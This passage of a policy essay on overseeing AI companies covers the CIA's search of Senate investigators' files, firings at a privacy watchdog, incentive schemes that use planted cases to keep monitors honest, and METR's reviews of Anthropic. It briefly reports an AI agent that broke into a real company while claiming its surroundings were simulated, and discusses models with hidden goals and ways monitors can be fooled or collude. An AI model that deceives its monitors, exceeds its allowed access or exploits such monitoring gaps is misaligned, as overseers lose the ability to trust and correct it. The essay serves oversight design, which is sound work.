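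In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its files to the Senate, so committee staff had to read them at a CIA facility in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied. The agency set aside a drive for the staff's own work and, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, agreed to stay out of it. The staff eventually received more than six million pages.

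In 2010, Feinstein said, CIA personnel twice removed documents they had already given the committee, more than 900 documents or pages in all. That year the committee's staff also found drafts of an internal CIA study, the Panetta Review, which reached some of the same damning conclusions as the staff did. When the CIA disputed the committee's findings in 2013, the drafts became important evidence that people inside the agency had agreed with those findings.

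The CIA maintained that the staff should never have had the drafts. In January 2014 its director, John Brennan, told Feinstein that agency personnel had searched the committee's side of the network to learn how the staff had obtained them. The CIA's acting general counsel, who had been a lawyer for the interrogation programme, reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein pointed out that the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times.

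Feinstein made the dispute public in a Senate speech on March 11, 2014. Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked the Senate's computers and called the idea beyond "the scope of reason". In July the CIA's inspector general concluded that five employees (two lawyers and three information technology staff) had improperly accessed the committee's drive or caused others to do so. CIA personnel had also read some of the Senate staff's emails. The criminal report against the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information.

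Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders, but nobody was punished. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. A panel Brennan appointed to consider discipline recommended none, saying the two sides had never clearly agreed on the rules for the network.

The committee still published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, and Congress restricted interrogation methods by law the next year. The inspector general also showed that an internal watchdog can find against its own agency. But the CIA owned the building, the computers and the logs, so it could watch its overseers. When METR investigated OpenAI in 2026, its staff likewise worked on the company's premises. There is no sign that OpenAI spied on them, but a permanent inspector should not have to rely on the company's restraint.

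### The privacy board and the phone records programme

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an executive branch agency that reviews the government's counterterrorism work. Congress created it within the White House in 2004, on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. Its only Democrat, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report. Congress then made the board an independent agency with five members and removed the statutory language saying that they served at the president's pleasure.

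The board published its most influential report in January 2014, on a programme that Snowden had revealed. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not the content. The FISA court had approved the programme repeatedly since 2006, but did not write an opinion fully explaining its legal basis until August 2013.

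The board, which had access to classified files, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It also concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and the programme was worth keeping with more safeguards.

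In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. Phone companies now keep the records, and the government needs a court order to request those linked to a specific number or similar term. In the Brennan Center's *Brief of Members of Congress as Amici Curiae* (2025), eleven members of Congress called the board's report instrumental in Congress's decision, though they were defending the board in court and had reason to praise it. A separate review group appointed by President Obama had also recommended ending the NSA's storage of the records, and a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015.

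Still, the board supplied an independent judgment, based on the secret files, of whether the programme worked, which the courts and the public had lacked. It did so only after a leak. The intelligence committees had known about the programme for years without stopping it, and the rebuilt board had no chair until shortly before the leak.

The board had less success with Section 702. The journalist Eric Tucker reported that in 2023 its three Democratic members recommended, over the Biden administration's objections, that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' messages. Congress renewed the provision in 2024 without adopting that recommendation.

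### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign within two days or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump dismissed all three. The White House did not ask the only Republican, Beth Williams, to resign, The Record reported. One seat was already empty, so the board had one member left and needed three for a quorum.

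Without a quorum, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, said in Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board* (2025) that the unfinished work included a nearly complete report on facial recognition at airports and a review of Section 702 ahead of the next vote in Congress. The European Union had relied on the board's reports when it judged whether Europeans' data was safe in the United States.

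The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes an earlier loss of the board's quorum, caused by vacant seats. Members hurried to finish several classified reports before the quorum lapsed. A failure by presidents and the Senate to fill seats can disable the board almost as effectively as dismissals can.

LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist, sued in February 2025. The case depends on whether the board's statute protects its members from dismissal without good cause, and whether the Constitution allows such protection.

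The statute does not mention dismissal. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, the former head of the FISA court, held that the board's independence implied protection from dismissal and ordered the government to restore both members. On July 1 the federal appeals court in Washington suspended that order. Its judges thought the government would probably win because the president can dismiss such officers at will unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and this one does not. In October the court paused the appeal to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

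Trump also dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In her case, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on June 29, 2026, that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, overruling a 1935 precedent that had allowed such restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the commission's executive power. The commission issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies on behalf of the United States.

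The privacy board does none of those things, and the Court declined to define the limits of executive power. LeBlanc and Felten can therefore argue that *Slaughter* does not apply to a purely advisory body, but their chances look poor. The ruling removed the precedent that most strongly supported independent boards. The statute also does not address removal, so the appeals court could rule against them on that ground without reaching the constitutional question.

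The case was still undecided on November 13, 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the dismissed members. On November 17, an appeals panel considered removals at two little-known government boards in light of *Slaughter*, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The timing suggests that the privacy board was one of them.

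A victory might not restore the quorum. Walton's order allowed Felten to serve until January 29, 2026, at the latest, and that date has passed. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028. If he returned, he and Williams would be one member short of a quorum.

The board's staff has kept working under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 it published a report that largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might miss threats if it searched too rarely for Americans' data. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes one critic who called it "a BethCLOB report", a pun on Williams's first name and the board's initials. A contributor to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy found the report comprehensive and thought it made a strong case for renewing Section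 702.

The staff does criticise the agencies. In another recent report, listed on PCLOB's *Events and Press* page, it concluded that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacks rigour and does little to direct the bureau's resources. The Section 702 report is harder to trust. It concluded that recent reforms had improved compliance, but about two weeks earlier the FISA court had reportedly objected to filtering tools that bypassed those reforms. Both judgments could be right, but nobody outside the government can compare them while the court's opinion is secret. A full board would also have included members with reason to publish their disagreements, as two members did in 2014.

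Other internal checks weakened at about the same time. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) cites a report that FBI Director Kash Patel had closed an office set up in 2020 to uncover misuse of surveillance.

### An inspector for AI monitoring

No country has an inspector devoted to how companies and governments use their access to AI systems. Several recent proposals would fill part of this gap. Deeks's expert board would examine national security AI, and De Mooy's reporting rules would cover the government's reviews of unreleased models. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to a Department of Energy evaluation programme. Developers that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. None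 of these proposals would have an outsider inspect how company employees read users' chats.

An inspector with that job would need a legal right to access logs, safety flags, police referrals and test records, and companies and agencies would need a duty to preserve them. The inspector should pick its own sample, whereas METR had to accept a range of dates that OpenAI chose. It should also work on its own computers, though it could test model internals inside the company's secure systems to avoid creating another copy of the weights that someone could steal. It should still keep its notes and searches where the company cannot read them.

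An inspector would often need more than documents, including enough computing power and staff who can examine activations and re-run models, as Anthropic's researchers did after the break-ins. Most people with these skills work for AI companies, which pay far more than governments. Many inspectors would come from the companies and hope to return, which raises the risk of regulatory capture. A waiting period before they could go back would help, but it would also make recruitment harder.

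Protection from dismissal is the hardest part to design in the United States after *Slaughter*. If Congress lets an inspector issue binding orders to AI companies, the inspector exercises executive power, so the president can probably dismiss them at will. A purely advisory inspector has a better claim to protection but cannot issue binding orders. The removal of CAISI's new head in April 2026 showed that dismissal is a real risk in this field.

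Congress could avoid the dilemma by placing the inspector in the legislative branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. The Supreme Court held in 1986 that such an official cannot carry out the laws, so an AI inspector on this model could investigate and publish, but a regulator or court would have to issue any orders. That division is workable, and Bovens's definition of accountability allows for it. *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers, so it would not prevent a state such as New York from protecting its own officers from dismissal.

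The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum requirements as one way for Congress to limit a president's control of an agency, since an agency with too few members cannot act. That may restrain the president when the agency is a regulator, but a president who wants less scrutiny can disable a watchdog just by dismissing members or leaving seats empty. An AI inspector should therefore be able to open inquiries and publish findings with a single member in office, and members should stay until their successors arrive.

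The inspector should also decide when to publish. A company or agency could propose redactions to protect users or trade secrets, or to keep a working hacking method secret, but would have to justify each one by a fixed deadline. A judge could settle disputes. Without such a rule, the inspector, like Wyden, would know about a problem but be unable to describe it publicly.

The Dutch power to halt an operation is probably the best model for forcing change, because it is narrow and the government can appeal. An AI inspector, or a regulator acting on its findings, might suspend one employee's access while a court considered the case, and the rest of the safety team could keep looking for users planning violence. The inspector could also order a company to notify users whose chats its staff had wrongly opened, unless that would endanger someone or spoil an investigation.

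## Giving monitors a reason to report honestly

An inspector with full access and strong legal powers may still do a careless job, or report whatever suits their employer. A second inspector could check the work but might have the same faults. Economists have therefore looked for rules under which even a selfish monitor does best by inspecting carefully and telling the truth.

### Hurwicz's guardians

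The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to Juvenal's question. He starts from the fact that rules do not enforce themselves. Even if nobody can gain by switching to another permitted action, people can still do something forbidden, such as take a bribe. So someone has to watch them, someone else has to watch the watcher, and so on.

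Hurwicz thinks the chain of supervisors can end in several ways. It can end with officials who are honest by conviction and powerful enough to keep others honest. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, so even a selfish supervisor has a reason to act if voters would find out. Guards can also watch one another in a circle. With three guards, the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second.

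Three guards who watch one another in a circle need no fourth guard, but Hurwicz says the arrangement succeeds only if watching produces honest behaviour. It would fail if the guards agreed to split the treasure or didn't bother to look.

Another of his examples comes closer to a solution. Staff at an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Senior judicial officials, who may have acted purely from self-interest, then set up a sting that led to arrests and helped their careers. Whoever runs a sting knows in advance what an honest subordinate would report, and can reward or punish subordinates based on what they actually report.

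### Rahman's planted cases

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, built a general payment scheme on this idea. A 2010 draft of the paper uses a restaurant to illustrate the problem. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

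Rahman suggests that Ann should sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

The same scheme can give a worker a reason to work. The principal (the person who wants the work done) usually tells the worker to work but occasionally, in secret, tells them to slack off. The monitor doesn't know which instruction the worker received and gets paid only for a report that matches it, so the monitor has a reason to check what the worker did. The worker gets paid for working when the monitor confirms it.

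Nobody has to monitor the monitor. If the monitor skimps on its work in a way that changes its reports, the planted cases will reveal this and the principal can withhold pay. If skimping would never change the reports, whatever the worker did, the monitor still catches everything it would have caught otherwise, so the principal has no need to prevent the skimping.

The scheme works, whatever people's preferences, if every way of disobeying the principal would show up in the reports under some form of monitoring, even one used only occasionally. In Rahman's example of a case where this fails, the worker plays solitaire, which looks exactly like work even to an attentive monitor. No payment can then make the monitor useful. The scheme would fail in the same way if an AI model had a secret loyalty but behaved normally in every test, unless auditors could find the loyalty in the model's internals.

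Rahman also assumes that the principal keeps the bargain, that people care only about their average earnings, and that payments can be as large as necessary. The scheme depends on the worker not telling the monitor about the secret instruction.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company hires a monitor to read flagged conversations. Reading one properly costs the monitor $50 in time and effort, and 2% of the cases are planted. The monitor earns a bonus, B, for each planted case they catch, and nothing else. Reading a case then brings in 0.02 × B on average, so it is worth the effort if

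0.02 × B ≥ $50, or B ≥ $2,500.

If the company plants only 0.5% of cases, the bonus has to rise to $50 ÷ 0.005 = $10,000. The company's average cost stays at $50 per case, but the monitor's income becomes much less predictable. A monitor who reads 200 cases a month would find no planted case in about 37% of months, compared with 2% at the higher rate. Most people would want extra pay for that risk.

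The monitor can also collect every bonus by flagging every case unread. The company can discourage this by charging for false alarms. Flagging everything saves $50 of work per case but incurs the charge on the 98% of cases that are harmless, so a charge of about $51 ($50 ÷ 0.98) removes the gain. Rahman's version instead pays the monitor for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. Either way, some unplanted cases will be dangerous, so someone has to examine every flag on an unplanted case to make sure the company doesn't penalise the monitor for a correct one.

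A monitor who learns which 20 of 1,000 cases are planted can flag those, collect $50,000 and leave the other 980 unread, and their record will still look perfect. Even partial knowledge weakens the incentive. If the monitor recognises seven of the 20 at a glance, only 13 of the remaining 993 cases can earn a further bonus, so the bonus per planted case has to rise to about $3,800 to make reading the rest worthwhile.

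Airports have this problem when they test baggage screeners. Many project stored images of guns or bombs onto X-rays of real baggage, and some require retraining for staff who miss too many. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 professional screeners rate 600 such images. About 34% showed a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% for those projected onto bags, so careful design can evidently make planted cases much more convincing.

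Money also can't fully correct for human inattention. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people detect rare targets, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did. Planting known cases makes targets more common, which might help by itself. However, the evidence is mixed. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan.

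### Who plants the cases

The company now has to trust whoever chooses the planted cases, keeps the list secret and makes the promised payments. That person could sell the list, plant only easy cases to make the company look vigilant, or pass off a real violation as a test.

Rahman's work suggests that the person who plants the cases should have no money at stake. A worker who also paid the monitor could avoid paying by doing the opposite of the secret plan. In a version of the scheme with two workers, all payments pass between the monitor and the workers, so the principal gains nothing by lying about the instructions. An AI company is not neutral, because a high catch rate helps it with regulators and customers, so an outside inspector would be a better choice.

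Trust in the person planting cases is still easier to manage than trust in the monitor, because that person doesn't need to read any real user's chats. They can also leave a sealed list of the answers with a third party before the review begins, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that incentives can make monitors more honest comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside auditors, whom the plants chose and paid. The fee was often too low to cover proper measurements, so some auditors probably invented readings.

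Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Other plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
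- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, measuring the same pollutants again for a random 20% of readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new rules, so the change did not come merely from hiring more honest firms.

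The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. If the researchers cap extreme readings, the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

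The experiment cannot show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of it. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket the higher fee if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them clients if they were not randomly assigned.

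There are two clues about the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if one of their clients had recently had a back-check. Because pollution varies from day to day, auditors could not predict what a back-check would find, so the researchers did not have to stage anything.

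According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015, using software that gives auditors and officials no choice over assignments. Plants pay a fixed fee. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment but leave the fees to separate guidelines.

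### Staff who review safety flags

An AI company could test its safety reviewers by secretly adding fake conversations to their queue. Some would show signs of a planned attack, while others would contain violent fiction or dark jokes. The company would need the harmless ones because a reviewer rewarded only for catching danger would report too many innocent people. OpenAI's reviewers look at a user's behaviour over time, so each planted account would need a believable history. If a reviewer reported a planted case, someone would have to withdraw it before the report reached the police.

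Back-checks don't require anyone to invent cases. A second reviewer, under a different manager, could reread a random sample of closed cases without knowing the original decision. The sample should also include some chats that the software never flagged, since reviewers can't correct mistakes they never see. The drawback is that another person sees users' private conversations.

Planted accounts could catch misuse as well. A company could create a fictitious account that appears to belong to a celebrity and investigate anyone who opened it without a work reason. American police departments have used similar tests, in which internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

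These tests mainly measure whether staff notice something and follow the rules. They would probably have missed the central problem in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI's reviewers saw the account and the company decided not to call the police. To test that decision, a planted case would have to reach senior leaders who didn't know it was a test. Similarly, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the June 27 alarm about a model's behaviour and let the test continue, so an unannounced drill would have to measure what staff did after they saw the warning.

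### Hired evaluators

AI companies usually choose their outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer, pay evaluators from that pool and assign them at random. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the tests. The regulator could also test evaluators by giving them what appears to be an ordinary job that includes a model with a deliberately hidden goal, like the one Anthropic used in its auditing experiment.

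Random assignment would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the experiment's first year. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and an evaluator needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for such complex work. That seems sensible, but a longer relationship gives the company more time to win the evaluator over.

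Back-checks would also prove less for AI than for pollution, where two laboratories can measure the same pollutant and compare the numbers. A second evaluator can confirm that a model scored 40% on a hacking test, but the score may not show whether the model is safe to release. Paying for accuracy would therefore suit narrow, repeatable tests much better than overall judgments of risk. If a regulator tied pay to agreement on those judgments, evaluators might write what they expected their colleagues to write.

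Honest evaluations might also change little without penalties for bad results. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about one in ten plants in the study had lost a utility connection in the year before the experiment. An AI developer that can ignore a bad evaluation has much less reason to improve its model.

### Collusion, new failures and missing answers

Collusion is the most obvious weakness. Rahman concedes that, with a single worker, nothing can stop the monitor from buying the worker's secret. In the illustration above, a list of the planted cases would save the monitor $50,000 of work for every 1,000 cases, so they could afford a large bribe. At an AI company, collusion may not require a bribe, because the people who plant cases and those who review them could report to the same boss and all benefit from a good score. Duflo and colleagues warn that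 their results might weaken over time if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. An accuracy bonus will also do little to persuade a reviewer to report honestly if they expect to lose their job over an unwelcome finding.

People can plant only failures they have thought of. Before the summer of 2026, a company might have planted chats about shootings, but probably not records of an agent that broke into a real company while insisting that its surroundings were simulated. The company can now plant copies of that incident, which will help with repeats. Random back-checks don't require anyone to imagine the failure first, but a small sample will seldom contain a very rare one.

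For many findings, nobody ever learns whether the monitor was right. If the police stop a user whom OpenAI has reported, no one can know whether that user would have attacked. Economists have a method for such cases, called peer prediction, which pays a monitor according to how well their report predicts another monitor's report on the same case. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that, if monitors start from the same beliefs, each does best by being honest as long as the others are honest too. The method fails if the monitors' observations are unrelated. Monitors may also earn just as much by all giving the same answer regardless of what they see, such as calling every chat harmless.

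*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to AI models. It scores a model's answer by how much that answer helps a second model predict the answer of a third. An empty answer gets little credit because it doesn't help with the prediction. But monitors with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer and get a good score. For example, several copies of the monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident would probably all have accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

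## Outside auditors and evaluators of AI companies

Even an evaluator with every reason to be honest can report only on what the company lets them see. AI companies have given outsiders very different amounts of access. In late 2026, six of them promised the White House they would hire outside auditors.

### What each kind of access can show

Outside evaluators need much less access to show that a danger exists than to show that it doesn't. One successful jailbreak through a public app proves that a safeguard can fail, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts prove little, because a more skilled attacker might succeed and the company may have stronger models that it has not released.

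| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use of a released model | The model can do something dangerous, or a safeguard fails | How dangerous unreleased models are |
| Deeper model access, such as versions without safeguards, written reasoning or activations | A rough ceiling on the model's abilities, and evidence of hidden goals | How the company uses the model and responds to warnings |
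| Logs | What models and staff did, and how often | Anything that nobody logged or that the company left out |
| Internal documents | Whether the company's conclusions follow from its evidence | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
| Interviews | How staff make decisions, and which records to ask for | Whether staff are right, and what they prefer not to mention |

Evaluators can conclude the most when they combine several kinds of access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of this approach, which led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR studied whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how the companies control their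 agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence METR wanted to publish.

METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that this deeper access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR also considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than an assessment of each model at its launch. That makes sense for this risk, because a company's staff may use a model for months before the public does.

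### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord is about a page long, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". On December 3, after meeting with the companies, the White House announced dates for the four layers. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) lists the dates.

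| Layer | What the company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Plan announced by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
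| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent board committee | To have directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | The company will "aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

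The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO*, an essay for Fortune, and warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she would profit from rules that require accredited auditors, but the accord's text confirms her criticism. In her example, which nothing in the accord would prevent, a firm helps to design a company's controls, agrees to test only a few of them, and then issues a favourable report.

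Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December date just by signing a contract. Under the accord's four layers, the auditors report only to the board committee, with no promise to show their reports to the government or the public. The committee could serve as a forum under Bovens's definition, since it can question managers and demand changes, but its members are directors of the company under review.

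Each company sets its own minimum standards, and the auditor then assesses whether its controls work "as intended" by the company, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The accord's promises also mainly concern dangerous models. An auditor could fulfil them without asking which employees read users' chats, so the accord does little about the misuse of monitoring data.

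### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic let an outside group review its safety claims before the accord existed. The company argues in written reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these reports, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR usually reads a fuller version than the public gets and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

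Even a review based mainly on documents can find mistakes. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and crude to provide much evidence about the risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

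In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their conclusion becomes less reassuring as models become more capable.

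Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's case depends partly on monitoring. The public version of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated checks on how the company's own staff and systems use its models, including some that run after the fact and some that can block an action. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

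Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR said that it changed none of its conclusions. But a company's power to veto reviews makes the published record hard to interpret, because outsiders would not normally learn of a blocked review.

#### Access like an employee's

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. However, it can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

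Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this material to evaluators, who then publish their reasoning and conclusions.

In a closely related project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The results appeared on November 5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's access. The project lasted more than eleven weeks and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time workers. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave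 it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR was quite uncertain, and wrote that it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for most of the speed-up.

The public could check little of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible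 interpretations, which even the researchers who saw it found hard to weigh. Other experts, who won't see this evidence, might well have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible, because methods that speed up AI research are valuable to competitors and could make AI more dangerous if they spread. But the redactions also protect the company from criticism of its evidence, and outsiders can't tell how much either motive mattered.

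Anthropic also gave METR and the public different accounts of AI's effect on its research. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up the research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

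Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed in current ones. Nobody outside the company knows whether METR's review affected the decision.

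Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents the company had missed. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it found the fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for METR.

### How the United States inspects accountants

Nobody regularly inspects the work of METR or other AI evaluators. Accounting had a similar gap until 2002. Investors rely on auditors to check a company's accounts, but the company pays the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work. Large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another then, and Deloitte gave Andersen a passing review around the time Enron collapsed.

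Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and gave a committee of independent directors the job of hiring the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), with which every firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register. An inspection runs as follows:

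1. The board's inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller firms at least every three years. They choose mainly audits that seem likely to have problems, and some at random.
2. They read the auditors' working papers, which firms must keep for seven years, and question the staff who did the audit.
3. They judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion, without repeating the whole audit.
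4. The board publishes a report that doesn't name the clients. Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

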